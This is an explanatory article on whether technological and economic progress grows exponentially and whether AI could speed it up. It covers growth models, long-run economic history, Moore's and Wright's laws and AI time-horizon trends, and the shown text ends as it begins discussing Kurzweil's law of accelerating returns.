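# Is technological progress exponential, and does AI speed it up?

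## What it means for progress to be exponential

Technological progress is improvement in what people can make and do with the resources they have. Economists usually measure it by productivity, engineers by the performance or price of particular devices, and AI researchers by test scores. Many writers call it exponential, and for decades some have expected AI to make it even faster. In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good argued that a machine better than people at all intellectual work could design better machines, which could in turn design even better ones. His argument now has practical importance because AI systems write code and run experiments for the companies that build their successors.

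In mathematics, exponential growth is growth by a constant percentage per year. It can be slow, although in everyday speech "exponential" means very fast. The growth economist Charles Jones notes in *The Past and Future of Economic Growth* (2021) that income per person in the United States has grown by about 2% a year for 150 years. This growth is exponential, and at that rate income doubles every 35 years.

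### Four kinds of growth

All four quantities in this table start at 100 and gain 10 in the first year.

| Growth | Rule | Level at years 0, 5, 10 | Growth in years 1, 5, 10 | Years until the next doubling, from years 0, 5, 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | add 10 every year | 100, 150, 200 | 10%, 7.1%, 5.3% | 10, 15, 20 |
| Exponential | add 10% every year | 100, 161, 259 | 10%, 10%, 10% | 7.3, 7.3, 7.3 |
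| Super-exponential | add 10%, then 12%, then 14%, and so on | 100, 192, 563 | 10%, 18%, 28% | 5.2, 3.4, 2.5 |
| Hyperbolic | 1,100 divided by (11 − years elapsed) | 100, 183, 1,100 | 10%, 16.7%, 100% | 5.5, 3, 0.5 |

Linear growth adds the same amount each year, so its percentage rate falls as the total rises. Exponential growth keeps the same percentage rate, which happens whenever a thing grows in proportion to its own size. *Exponential growth is the baseline*, a post on the blog The Roots of Progress, gives the example of an economy that invests 10% of its resources each year and gets back 1.3 units for every unit invested. That economy grows by 3% a year as long as both numbers hold.

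Growth is super-exponential when its percentage rate keeps rising, so that doubling times shrink. Hyperbolic growth is the extreme case. In the table, each hyperbolic doubling takes half as long as the one before (5.5 years, then 2.75, then 1.4), so infinitely many doublings fit into 11 years, and at year 11 the formula divides by zero. The super-exponential row is higher than the hyperbolic row at year 5, but its formula gives a finite value for every year.

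People often confuse faster-than-exponential growth with hyperbolic growth, partly because of a convenient equation. Let A be the level of technology and dA/dt the speed at which it rises, and suppose that dA/dt = kA^p for some constants k and p. Growth is linear if p = 0, exponential if p = 1, and hyperbolic if p is above 1 (the table's last row has p = 2). In this family, everything faster than an exponential reaches infinity at a finite date. But the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, points out that this is not true of all equations. Under dA/dt = A log A, the percentage growth rate rises forever, but A stays finite at every date. Rising growth rates alone therefore do not show that growth is hyperbolic. Nor does using a hyperbolic model mean predicting a real infinity, which Ord doubts anyone in the field expects. The claim is only that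 the curve fits well for a while, before some limit takes over.

### Straight lines and S-curves

On a logarithmic scale, equal distances represent equal ratios rather than equal amounts, so the step from 100 to 200 is as tall as the step from 200 to 400. A quantity that grows exponentially, by the same percentage every year, therefore rises the same distance each year, and its graph is a straight line. If a quantity A grows at a yearly rate g, then after t years log A(t) = log A(0) + t × log(1 + g). The slope of the line is log(1 + g), so faster growth gives a steeper line. Super-exponential growth curves upwards, and linear growth flattens out.

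To turn a growth rate into a doubling time, divide 70 by the percentage. Jones uses this "rule of 70" in the other direction for Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a computer chip doubles about every two years: 70 divided by 2 gives 35% a year. (That figure assumes continuous compounding. From one year's end to the next, the rise is 41%.)

Logarithmic charts make almost everything look smooth. The blog Nintil plots a population whose growth rate has halved, and the line still looks nearly straight on a logarithmic scale. When a chart covers many doublings, the size of the total rise makes a change in pace easy to miss.

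The same problem makes an S-curve hard to recognise from its lower half. The standard S-curve, the logistic, adds a braking term to the exponential equation, giving dA/dt = kA − kA²/K, where K is a ceiling. If k is 10% a year, the starting quantity is 100 and the ceiling is 10,000, the growth rate is 9.9% at the start and still 9% when the quantity has risen tenfold. It doesn't fall to 5% until the quantity reaches 5,000, half the ceiling. With ordinary measurement errors, the first tenfold rise would be hard to distinguish from a true exponential.

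METR, a research non-profit in Berkeley, estimates the time horizon of AI models, which is the length of software task a model completes with 50% probability, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. METR found that time horizons grew exponentially. Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, fitted an S-curve to the same data and found an inflection point in June 2025, after which growth should have begun to level off. They acknowledged that the data alone could not rule out either curve. METR's plot, which ran until May 2026, still showed an exponential increase, according to Nguyen and Fithian (2026) in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*.

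Early S-curve forecasts have a poor record, and not only because the data are noisy. Nintil fitted logistic curves to a long series on the cost of computing, each time using only the data available by some earlier year, and later data kept breaking the fits. Each fit estimates the ceiling of the techniques then in use, but a new S-curve starts when engineers switch to a new technique. According to The Roots of Progress, whole economies grow exponentially, although no single technology does, because many S-curves add up. That growth lasts only as long as new curves keep starting. Ge and colleagues proved a version of this for S-curves that are multiplied together, where growth continues until the last curve bends and then stops.

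### What to measure, and in which unit

Technology can't be measured directly. For a whole economy, the usual proxy is total factor productivity (TFP), which the US Bureau of Labor Statistics (2026) calculates by dividing an index of real output by an index of combined labour and capital. If woodcutters get more axes, they produce more wood per person, but TFP accounts for the extra axes as added capital. TFP rises if someone designs a better way of cutting. Output per person doesn't adjust for capital, and it also changes with the hours people work.

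TFP is a residual, and it moves for reasons that have little to do with invention. It grew 0.8% in 2025, according to the Bureau's *Total factor productivity, 2025*. The St. Louis Fed's *Private Nonfarm Business Sector* series on FRED shows 3.9% growth in 2021 and −1.1% in 2022. The series also reflects efficiency, returns to scale and the movement of resources between uses, so the fall in 2022 doesn't mean technology got worse, and averages over a decade or more are safer. TFP also has a longer-term bias because it weights each advance by its share of the economy's output. The economic historian Gregory Clark, whom Nintil quotes, argues that this hides much of what happened in England before 1800, when books, glass, spices and gunpowder got cheaper or better but ordinary households bought little of them.

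The performance or price of one device is much easier to measure, but a chip's speed does not show how much richer it makes people. Patent counts cover many fields but give a trivial patent the same weight as a great one. AI benchmarks are standard sets of questions or tasks, usually scored by the share a model gets right. That share cannot exceed 100%, so it cannot grow exponentially for long, however fast the models improve.

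Whether progress is exponential can depend on the unit used to measure it. In chess, for example, players' strength is usually given in Elo points, and a lead of 400 points means odds of 10 to 1 (ignoring draws). Suppose a program starts level with a fixed opponent and gains 50 points every year. Its odds of winning are 10 to 1 after 8 years, 100 to 1 after 16 and 1,000 to 1 after 24, while its win rate rises from 50% to 91%, 99% and 99.9%. The same improvement is linear in Elo, exponential in odds, and levels off near 100% in win rate. Ord uses chess to show that "linear or exponential?" may have no single answer, and *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026) makes the related point that playing strength has no upper bound while the win rate does.

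General measures of AI have the same problem. The research group Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), whose units are arbitrary. When the index was launched, a gain of 5 points corresponded to roughly a doubling of METR's time horizon. At that rate, models that gained 10 points every year would look linear on the index while their time horizon quadrupled annually. Epoch AI took the logarithm of the time horizons before testing for acceleration in *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026), to get a roughly straight line. An exponential curve on that logarithmic scale is a double exponential in hours.

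Even when progress is measured in working time, equal proportional gains may not be equally difficult. Nguyen and Fithian re-analysed METR's results for 228 tasks and 26 AI models, letting a task's difficulty for AI vary freely with the time a human needs to do it. Difficulty hardly rose between about 2 and 30 minutes. Going from a horizon of 3 minutes to one of 30 minutes was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

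Some conclusions still hold when the unit changes. If a quantity reaches infinity at a finite date, so does its logarithm, whereas a quantity can grow super-exponentially when its logarithm does not. A sudden break in a trend also remains a break on any smooth rescaling. But Ord notes that an infinity can be an artefact of the measure. A machine's average time between failures, for example, becomes infinite when its reliability reaches 100%, though nothing strange has happened. The choice of unit matters less for economic questions, because a 1% saving in inputs is worth 1% of costs wherever the economy starts. Nobody has an equivalent for "intelligence", so a claim of exponential progress there means little without a stated scale.

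### Where new technology comes from in the models

To ask whether AI changes the pace, one needs some account of what sets it. Most of the work on this question starts from the idea production function:

dA/dt = δ L^λ A^(1−β)

Here A is the level of technology and dA/dt is how much it rises per year. L is research effort, for instance the number of researchers. The constant δ sets how productive each unit of effort is.

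The exponent λ is the duplication parameter. With λ = 1, twice as many researchers produce twice as much progress per year; with λ = 0.5 they produce only 1.4 times as much, because they repeat each other's work and get in each other's way. The exponent β is the difficulty parameter, and it is easiest to read after dividing both sides by A, which turns the left side into a percentage growth rate:

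(dA/dt)/A = δ L^λ A^(−β)

If β were 0, a fixed number of researchers could sustain exponential growth forever. With β = 1, a fixed number of researchers adds the same absolute amount of technology every year. With β = 3, each time technology doubles, the same number of researchers can achieve only an eighth of the previous growth rate.

The parameter β depends on the unit too. In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2017) count anything that raises productivity by a constant percentage as one idea, and they concede that a more accurate title would ask whether exponential growth is getting harder to achieve. They estimate a β of 0.2 for Moore's law. If they had counted transistors along one edge of the chip instead of over its whole area, they would have estimated 0.4 from the same history.

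Now let research effort grow at a steady rate n. For technology to grow at a steady rate g as well, the right-hand side of the second equation has to stay constant. L^λ grows at λn per year, and A^(−β) shrinks at βg per year. The two cancel when λn = βg, so

g = λn/β

The economy also tends towards this rate. If technology grows faster, problems get harder more quickly than effort expands, so growth slows. If it grows more slowly, the opposite happens and growth speeds up.

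Bloom and colleagues estimate that US research effort has grown by 4.3% a year since the 1930s. Jones gives a β of about 3, assuming λ = 1. Then g = 1 × 4.3 / 3, or about 1.4% a year, close to the roughly 1.5% a year by which TFP actually grew. The match doesn't test the theory, since β was estimated from the same history. But the example shows how steady growth can hide the increasing research effort needed to sustain it. Effort rises by 4.3% every year, but increasing difficulty offsets the whole gain, so the growth rate stays the same.

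If research effort stopped growing, progress would continue but no longer be exponential. With these values, the growth rate would halve in a little over 20 years and keep falling. If instead the number of researchers doubled overnight and then grew at 4.3% as before, technology would at first advance twice as fast, at 2.9% a year. The rate would then fall back to 1.4%, leaving technology about 26% above its old path. Economists call this a level effect rather than a growth effect.

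### Three separate questions

Past progress was exponential if the historical record shows that a specific quantity grew at a roughly constant percentage rate over a long enough period. The answer can differ between an economy and a chip.

A one-time increase in the rate of progress would leave an exponential path exponential, with a steeper line on a logarithmic chart. In Ord's example, AI that made research ten times as fast, with everything else unchanged, would turn the path A(t) into A(10t), and society would get a decade of progress every year. Under the idea production function, a lasting increase of that size would be hard to achieve. A one-time addition of AI researchers raises the level of technology but not its long-run growth rate. For growth to stay ten times as fast, research effort would have to grow by 43% a year instead of 4.3%.

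Whether AI makes the growth rate keep rising depends on a feedback that the example left out. If AI does the research, then L grows because A grows, so progress speeds up further progress. In the simplest case, this feedback outweighs the growing difficulty of research if the ratio λ/β is above 1. In a path that Ord considers plausible, the growth rate climbs as machines take over more of the work, then settles at a new, higher constant once they do all of it. The curve is super-exponential during the climb, so a few years of rising growth rates would fit either this path or one in which the rate keeps rising.

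## The long-run record of economic growth

Whether past growth looks exponential depends on the quantity and the period. Davidson (2021), in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, notes that income per person in the richest economies has grown at a constant rate for about 150 years, while gross world product, the total output of the world economy, has grown faster and faster over the last 10,000 years. Economists have fitted this record with hyperbolas, a single exponential, a series of exponentials and a series of straight lines. These curves lead to very different forecasts.

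### More people, more ideas

*Population Growth and Technological Change* (Kremer 1993) derives the hyperbola from two assumptions, that the level of technology limits population and that population drives technology.

The first assumption comes from Thomas Malthus. Land is fixed, so each extra worker adds less output than the one before. Population rises when income per person is above subsistence and falls when it is below, so better technology increases the population but leaves income per person unchanged. Suppose output is A × P^α, where A is technology, P is population and 1 − α is land's share of output. Income per person is then A × P^(α−1), which stays constant only if P rises in proportion to A^(1/(1−α)). With a land share of one third, which Kremer considers generous, population rises with the cube of technology, so a 1% improvement in technology supports about 3% more people.

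The second assumption is that everyone has the same chance of inventing something. An invention costs the same however many people use it, so twice as many people produce twice as many inventions, and everybody can use them all. This is the idea production function with the whole population as the research effort, λ = 1 and β = 0:

(dA/dt)/A = δP

Population grows three times as fast as technology, so

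(dP/dt)/P = 3δP

The percentage growth rate of population is therefore proportional to population itself. If c stands for 3δ and P₀ for the starting population, the solution is

P(t) = P₀ / (1 − cP₀t)

and the denominator reaches zero after 1/(cP₀) years.

Kremer tested this on estimates of world population from 1 million BC to 1990. The yearly growth rate was about half a percentage point higher for every additional billion people. If that relationship held exactly, a population of 1 billion would reach 2 billion after 100 years, 4 billion after 150, 8 billion after 175 and infinity after 200. For a while the real population grew roughly this fast. It passed 1 billion between 1800 and 1850, 2 billion around 1930 and 4 billion in the 1970s. But by then its growth rate was falling from a peak of 2% a year in the 1960s.

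The loop weakened because there is a limit to how fast population can grow. Once technology improved faster than population could grow, income per person rose above subsistence. Rising income lets more children survive when people are poor, but at high incomes people have fewer children, partly because their time is worth more and partly because they spend more on each child's education. Extra output then made people richer instead of more numerous, so it no longer produced a proportional increase in inventors. In Kremer's more general version, which allows ideas to get harder to find, growth then settles at the rate g = λn/β from the previous section, with n now the growth rate of population. If population stops growing, technological growth fades too, unless something else, such as AI, replaces the missing researchers.

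A rival explanation is that technological progress speeds itself up regardless of the number of people. Kremer calculated that, to match the population record, technological growth would have had to become eight times as fast when the level of technology doubled after the Second World War, but nothing like that happened.

He also looked for societies that had lost contact with each other. When the ice sheets melted around 10,000 BC, rising seas cut off the Americas, Australia, Tasmania and small Flinders Island from the Old World. By 1500 the Old World had the most advanced technology and 4.85 people per square kilometre, while the Americas had 0.36 and Australia had 0.026. The Tasmanians had lost the ability to make bone tools, and the people of Flinders Island had died out. The ranking matches the order of the regions by land area, and so their likely order by initial population. If technology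 were unrelated to population, the chance of the four surviving regions falling in this order would be 1 in 24. This is suggestive, but a large landmass also has more plants and animals to domesticate, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the number of inventors.

### A sequence of growth modes

The economist Robin Hanson agrees that growth has accelerated, but thinks it did so in a few jumps. *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (Hanson 1998) uses a series for world economic output that the economic historian Brad De Long built largely from population estimates. With newer figures for prehistory, the series has 54 data points going back to 2 million BC. Hanson fitted two models to it. The first adds up four exponentials, and the second, which he prefers, combines three exponentials through a formula that lets each transition be abrupt or gradual.

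| Mode | Doubling time, three modes | Dominant from | Doubling time, four modes | Dominant from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Foraging | 224,000 years | 2 million BC | 230,000 years | 2 million BC |
| Farming | 909 years | 4856 BC | 860 years | 4700 BC |
| Unnamed | – | – | 58 years | 1730 |
| Industry | 6.3 years | 2020 | 15 years | 1903 |

Growth is exponential within each mode. A faster mode begins small and coexists with the old economy until it outgrows it. Farming replaced foraging abruptly, plausibly because the two compete for land and labour. The transition from farming to industry was slow because the two helped each other. Hanson suggests that the faster modes didn't start earlier because a new mode may need an economy of some minimum size, density or technical level.

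The three-mode fit has an average error of 1.7%, against 10% for the best hyperbola, which reaches infinity in 2004. But the comparison favours the modes, because each of Hanson's fits has eight adjustable numbers and a hyperbola has about three. A curve with more adjustable numbers will nearly always fit the data more closely.

Later growth is a fairer test of his preferred fit, which has not done well on it. The formula puts growth at about 5.5% a year at the 2020 crossover, halfway between the farming and industry rates. But gross world product doubled between 2000 and 2019, growing about 3.7% a year. The four-mode fit, with its 15-year doubling time, was closer but still predicted growth that was too fast.

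### Steady growth, or straight lines

The case for steady exponential growth rests mostly on the United States. Income per person there has grown by an average of 1.7% a year since 1820, according to *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate* (Roodman, 2020). At that rate, income grows about 29-fold over two centuries. Jones's figure of 2% covers only the last 150 years. The US record is useful because the country has long been near the technological frontier, whereas Japan and other fast growers were partly copying existing techniques from elsewhere.

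It's hard to explain why growth has been so regular. Standard growth models produce a constant rate only when the modeller builds one in, usually by assuming that population or technology grows steadily for reasons outside the model. Roodman points out that US population growth fell from 2.9% a year in the 1820s to 0.7% in the 2010s, while growth in income per person hardly changed. If population growth drove income growth, income growth should have slowed. Research effort has grown much faster than population, by 4.3% a year since the 1930s, and this may have made up the difference. But research effort can't outgrow population forever, because the share of people who do research can't exceed 100%.

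Growth in total output can slow even when income per person grows at a steady exponential rate. If US income per person grew at its average rate throughout, the whole economy grew by about 4.6% a year in the 1820s but only 2.4% in the 2010s, because population growth slowed.

The New York University economist Thomas Philippon tested whether total factor productivity (TFP) grows by a constant percentage or by a constant amount. In Philippon (2023), *Additive Growth*, US TFP starts at 1 in 1947 and gains about 0.025 every year. That is 2.5% growth at first, 1.25% once TFP has doubled and 1% after 60 years. On this account, the productivity slowdown that has puzzled economists occurs because the same yearly gain is a smaller percentage of a higher TFP.

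Philippon tested the two models on forecasts. At each date he estimated the recent trend, projected it forward as either a constant percentage or a constant amount, and compared the results with what happened. For the postwar US, the typical 20-year error was 0.069 with constant amounts and 0.112 with constant percentages. He then simulated 5,000 histories in which growth really was exponential, to see how often chance alone would favour the straight line. An advantage as large as the one he found in 10-year forecasts appeared in about 2% of them, or 4% if he kept only histories with a slowdown. Constant amounts also gave better forecasts in each of 23 countries, using data from 1890 to 2019. Even Taiwan's TFP, which rose fivefold between 1955 and 2017, grew in a nearly straight line.

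Output per hour can still curve upwards when TFP grows additively, because a more productive economy also accumulates more capital. This may be one reason US income has looked more exponential than US TFP.

A single straight line doesn't fit several centuries, however. For earlier periods, Philippon roughly estimated TFP from British income per person, using what he calls heroic assumptions. He found almost no growth before 1650, then three straight lines, each steeper than the last. The growth rates in this table are derived from his figures.

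| Period | Added each year (1930 level = 100) | Growth rate at the start | Growth rate at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1650–1830 | 0.105 | 0.35% | 0.2% |
| 1830–1930 | 0.46 | 0.9% | 0.5% |
| 1930–2019 | 4.18 | 4.2% | 0.9% |

The yearly gain rose more than fourfold in 1830 and ninefold in 1930. Philippon links these breaks to general-purpose technologies, such as electric power and the internal combustion engine, which took decades to spread through factories. He switches from British to US data in 1930, which could affect the size of that break. But a statistical test on US data alone dates a break to 1933, so the switch alone doesn't explain it.

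In *Is growth linear, not exponential?*, The Roots of Progress found the twentieth-century evidence compelling but the long-run model incomplete. Its main objection is that the model doesn't explain when breaks come or how large they are. Philippon suggests that a break has a constant chance of 0.5% to 1% each year. But straight lines can only add up to the acceleration of the last few thousand years if the breaks get larger and closer together, and a constant chance doesn't produce that. The Roots of Progress also asks why computers haven't caused a break, and whether the break might be late, as it was with electricity.

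### A hyperbola with random shocks

In 1960 Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fitted a hyperbola to 2,000 years of world population and announced that it would become infinite on Friday 13 November 2026. They were evidently joking, as Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, notes. Roodman, who worked there, wanted a version of the model that allowed for chance, because plagues and wars push an economy off its path, and in an accelerating system an early setback can delay everything that comes after it.

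In simplified form, the model in Roodman's paper is

growth rate of Y = sY^B − d + random shocks

where Y is gross world product, s is a constant and d is the rate at which productive capacity decays. The exponent B matters most. Apart from the shocks, growth is exponential if B is 0 and hyperbolic if B is above 0. Kremer's simplest model, applied to population, has B = 1.

Roodman estimates a B of 0.55 (standard error 0.05) for world product since 10,000 BC, so each doubling of the economy raises its growth rate by about 46%. In half of the model's simulations from the 2019 economy, world product reaches infinity by 2047. Other choices of data move the median year to 2041 or 2060. In simulations that start from 10,000 BC, actual world product stays mostly between the 40th and 60th percentiles of the simulated paths.

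The model also underpredicts growth in the nineteenth century and overpredicts it by a widening margin since 1960. When Roodman extended the data back to 1 million BC, the fitted model implied a 98% chance that growth among early humans would never take off. When he fitted it to income per person in France, as a stand-in for the technological frontier, growth exploded by 6600 BC in the median simulated history.

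Roodman does not expect infinite output, which would conflict with physics. In one variant of his model, where economic activity uses up natural resources, growth still accelerates, but then the resources run out and output falls to zero. He concludes that the world economy is less stable than the last two centuries suggest, and that it could either collapse or, most plausibly through AI, speed up enormously.

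### How far the ancient data can be trusted

All of the very long-run fits depend on estimates of how many people lived thousands of years ago. Garfinkel (2020), in *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, traced Kremer's figures for 10,000 BC to 400 BC to what seems to be a single speculative paragraph in an older book. Kremer's three earlier figures come from the ecologist Edward Deevey. Hanson (2000) dropped them in a later version of his paper because Deevey had cited no sources and had never published them in a peer-reviewed journal. Estimates of world product are even less certain, since most of the ancient ones come from multiplying these populations by a guess at income per person.

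Whether population growth appears to have sped up long before industry depends heavily on the estimate for the year 1. In Kremer's table, world population was 4 million in 10,000 BC, 170 million in the year 1 and 425 million in 1500. It grew 2.5-fold in the last 1,500 years of that period. At the same rate, it would have grown about 450-fold in the previous 10,000 years, but the table shows only a 42-fold rise, so growth seems to have sped up. If 231 million people were alive in the year 1, 36% more than in the table, the two growth rates would be equal and the acceleration would disappear. A climate-modelling database that Roodman used to weight his data puts the uncertainty for that year at plus or minus 75%.

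Roodman checked whether such errors matter by lowering all his figures by their stated uncertainty, then raising them all. The median year moved only to 2050 or 2043. But this check tilts the whole curve in one direction, so it doesn't test what happens if the estimate for one date is too low and the next too high, which could create or hide an acceleration.

Using Kremer's figures up to 1700, Garfinkel estimated that the exponent corresponding to B lies between about −0.2 and 0.5. This range includes exponential growth and excludes Kremer's value of 1, but Garfinkel puts little weight on it, given the data. He also found that Kremer's model may stop predicting a hyperbola when one of its parameters is taken from more recent data. This can happen through the difficulty parameter β. In Kremer's general version, the growth rate of population is proportional to P raised to a power equal to λ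 minus β times land's share. With λ = 1 and a land share of one third, the power is 1 if β is 0, and two thirds if β is 1. If β is 3, as Jones estimates for the modern US, the power is 0 and growth is exponential. Adding capital to the model can lower land's share to about 0.1, which raises the power to 0.7 even with β at 3. So whether the model predicts a hyperbola depends on details of the economy that nobody can measure for the year 1000.

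Participants in this debate agree that growth rose in the centuries around the industrial revolution, but disagree about whether the rise continued an old trend or was a one-off change. Garfinkel thinks a one-off change fits the evidence at least as well. Farming societies got nearly all their energy from plants and animals, moved goods no faster than wind or horses allowed, and did almost no organised research. All of this changed within a few centuries. In one account he cites, by the economic historian Robert Allen, the cause was a chain of events that need not happen again: expanding trade raised English wages, expensive labour made machines worth inventing, and cheap coal made them worth running.

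The AI researcher Paul Christiano disagreed in the comments on Garfinkel's post. He accepted that the figures for the year 1 might be useless, but thought this added uncertainty rather than supporting separate jumps. He argued that the idea of farming and industry as sudden revolutions is itself a folk impression based on poor evidence. He also objected that a series of exponentials has many more adjustable numbers and fits poorly after 1500, where the data are best, because the growth rate kept rising for centuries. Garfinkel replied that a transition between two kinds of economy could easily take several centuries, and that potatoes and maize from the Americas had raised Old World populations during that period.

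In the same comments, Roodman defended the hyperbola on narrower grounds. He argued that Garfinkel had mostly tested whether growth was proportional to size, so that B equals 1, but any B above 0 mathematically leads to infinity. He also argued that nobody can say which curve fits better without specifying how the random errors behave, which most papers in this literature leave out. Yet he agreed that growth may well have come in episodes. When fitted only to data up to 1700, his own model gave a probability of about 10% to output as high as that of 1820. But episodic growth would still explode within a finite time if each new mode grew far faster than the last and arrived sooner, as in Hanson's series.

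By the end of the exchange, Garfinkel considered the two views about equally plausible. Cold Takes' *A note on historical economic growth* says the past data fit accelerating growth reasonably well, though ambiguously. That seems a little generous for the period before 1500, where one uncertain population figure can determine the result. The evidence for acceleration after 1500 is much stronger, but a single acceleration can't show whether accelerations recur.

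### Forecasts for the next hundred years

| Reading | Forecast |
|---|---|
| Hyperbola (Roodman) | Growth rates climb steeply within decades, with a median explosion date of 2047, or the system collapses |
| Population loop with falling births (Kremer) | Growth slows as population growth slows |
| Growth modes (Hanson) | A new mode may begin within the century, with a doubling time of weeks |
| Steady exponential | US income per person rises 5- to 7-fold |
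| Straight lines (Philippon) | Without a new break, US TFP rises by about 85% and its growth rate falls below 0.5% |
| One-off industrial revolution (Garfinkel) | History gives little reason to expect another acceleration |

The straight-line forecast is less gloomy than it looks. Output per hour would rise about 2.5-fold, because capital would also accumulate. And if the chance of a break is 0.5% to 1% a year, the chance of at least one in a century is 39% to 63%.

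World growth over the next 10 to 20 years will be the strongest test of the hyperbola. On a smooth hyperbola with B = 0.55, the growth rate equals 1 / (0.55 × years left before infinity). An infinity in 2047 would have required about 6.5% growth in 2019, well above the actual rate, and would require about 18% by 2037. Random shocks can postpone the date, so one ordinary decade doesn't refute Roodman's model, but each one makes it harder to dismiss the period since 1960 as a temporary deviation.

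A new growth mode should appear first in a small part of the economy. Hanson notes that fast-growing activities are common and almost always slow down once the size of the surrounding economy limits them. A sign of a new mode would be a sector that keeps the same doubling time as it grows from a tiny share of world output to a large one.

It takes years of data to tell linear growth from exponential growth. Philippon gives a simplified example in which the trend is known, growth starts at 2% a year and measurement noise is 1%. The linear and exponential forecasts separate clearly after about 10 years. At the current US growth rate of under 1%, this would take more than 20 years. A break in the trend would make the two even harder to distinguish, because a steeper straight line and an accelerating curve look much the same for the first few years.

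## Progress in single technologies and the research effort behind it

Price records for single products are much more reliable than estimates of the ancient economy, although few go back more than several decades. Many show costs falling exponentially. They don't show how much work each further improvement takes, which has mostly increased.

### Moore's law and Wright's law

In 1965 Gordon Moore, a co-founder of Intel, plotted the number of components on a chip on a logarithmic scale and drew a straight line through a handful of points. He first gave a doubling time of one year and revised it to two in 1975. Our World in Data's *What is Moore's Law?* (2023) calls it an observation of a long-term trend and not a law of nature. Forecasters now use the name for any technology whose cost falls by a constant percentage each year:

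p(t) = p₀ e^(−μt)

where p₀ is the starting cost and μ the yearly rate of decline.

Wright's law is older and comes from a 1936 study of aircraft manufacture. It makes cost depend on cumulative production, the total number of units ever made, instead of on time. Each doubling of that total, Z, lowers the cost by the same percentage:

p = p₁ Z^(−w)

The usual explanation is that people learn by making things. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (Lafond, Bailey and colleagues, 2017) estimates w at 0.38 for solar panels, so the price fell by about 23% with each doubling of cumulative production.

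The two laws are hard to tell apart when production grows exponentially. Cumulative production of solar panels grew by 37% a year, so it doubled every 2.2 years. A 23% price cut with each doubling is therefore about 11% a year, the same rate as fitting Moore's law directly gives. In general, if cumulative production Z grows as e^(rt), Wright's law becomes p = p₁ e^(−wrt), which is Moore's law with μ = wr.

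Even when production is irregular, the two laws are hard to tell apart, because cumulative production is a running total, which smooths out good and bad years. The yearly growth of magnesium production, for example, varied three times as much as the growth of its cumulative total. When Lafond and colleagues tested both laws on 51 products, Wright's law forecast only slightly better, even with the unfair advantage of using each product's actual future production, which a real forecaster wouldn't know.

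The choice between Wright's law and Moore's law matters for policy. A subsidy that speeds up production also makes the product cheaper sooner if Wright's law describes a cause, but not under Moore's law. The correlation between production and cost doesn't show that production lowers costs, because lower prices also lead people to buy more. Lafond and colleagues cite one study that counts against Wright's law. It measured experience by patents and found that costs fell exponentially even in fields where experience had not grown exponentially.

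### How well the trends forecast

Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, collected cost records for 66 technologies and kept the 53 that had improved by a statistically significant amount. Crude oil, petrol and nuclear electricity were among the 13 they dropped. Their results therefore apply to technologies already known to be improving. Not every technology improves. The price of coal has had no clear trend for 150 years, while the price of solar panels fell by a factor of about 2,330 between 1956 and 2013.

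The study made 6,391 forecasts from past dates, using only the data available at each date, and compared them with what happened. Each forecast took the average of the previous five yearly changes in log cost and projected it up to 20 years ahead. In the study's model, cost changes each year by the trend plus a random shock. The shocks are permanent, so an unusually large drop in one year lowers the cost in every later year.

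Errors then have two sources. Shocks accumulate, and the estimated trend is itself slightly wrong, which matters more the further it is projected. For a forecast τ years ahead based on m yearly changes, the expected squared error grows roughly in proportion to

τ + τ²/m

Farmer and Lafond also had to allow for good years tending to follow good years, because without this correction the model's predicted squared errors were about half as large as the real ones. The corrected formula fitted well at nearly all horizons. It implies that the typical error 20 years ahead is about 12 times the error one year ahead.

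Those errors are large, so a trend like this is useful for estimating odds but not for predicting the actual price. Solar panels cost $0.82 per watt in 2013 and had been getting about 10% cheaper each year. Using 33 yearly changes, the model gives a median price of about $0.15 for 2030, with a 95% range from about $0.02 to $1.20. It also gives a 5% chance that panels will be no cheaper in 2030 than in 2013.

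Farmer and Lafond's tests also bear on whether the rate of improvement stays constant. Their forecasts got better when they used longer histories, as one would expect if the rate were constant. They found this with histories of up to 16 yearly changes and much the same with up to 35, though only five records were long enough for that. For forecasts more than 11 years ahead, progress was slightly slower than predicted, though few records were long enough to test this.

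### Shrinking doubling times in computing

The series in this collection typically cover 15 or 20 years, which is too short to show a slow change in the doubling time. *Superexponential Long-term Trends in Information Technology* (Nagy, Farmer and colleagues, 2011) uses six much longer series, which Koh and Magee had assembled and described as roughly exponential. They cover data storage, data transmission and speed of calculation, each with and without cost taken into account. Five begin in the nineteenth century. The series run from punch cards to optical disks and from mechanical calculators to integrated circuits, and include only machines that set a new record.

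Nagy and colleagues fitted a curve with an adjustable shape parameter, here called s:

y(t) = (1 + s(a + bt))^(1/s)

As s approaches 0, this becomes an ordinary exponential. If s is negative, the doubling time shrinks by a fixed amount each year and reaches zero at a finite date, so growth is hyperbolic. In all six series, s was negative by a statistically significant amount, which rules out a single exponential.

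It does not establish a hyperbola. The estimated dates at which the hyperbolas would reach infinity were too uncertain to mean anything, and two exponentials joined at a break fitted slightly better in five of the six series. A double exponential, in which the growth rate itself grows exponentially, did nearly as well as the hyperbola. As with world output, a few jumps and a smooth acceleration can produce almost the same record. Nagy and colleagues also warn that they tested how well the curves fitted past data, not how well the curves forecast.

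Several computing trends have since slowed down. Luke Muehlhauser and Lila Rieber pointed out in *Exponential and non-exponential trends in information technology* (2014) that processor clock speeds had stopped improving exponentially in 2004, after which chipmakers put several processors on each chip instead. The capacity of memory chips had doubled every 18 months for two decades. From 1998 it doubled every two years, and between 2006 and 2010 it doubled only once. Hard drive prices had fallen exponentially for about 30 years when floods in Thailand destroyed several factories in 2011. Prices rose and then stayed comparatively flat. However, the number of computations per dollar was still growing exponentially.

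### Kurzweil's law of accelerating returns

The inventor Ray Kurzweil built the best-known argument for accelerating progress on this history. His argument in *The Law of Accelerating Returns* (Kurzweil, 2001) starts with feedback, in which people use the best methods from one stage of technology to create the next. For example, engineers use existing computers to design new ones. Kurzweil thinks this feedback occurs in every evolutionary process, including biological evolution.

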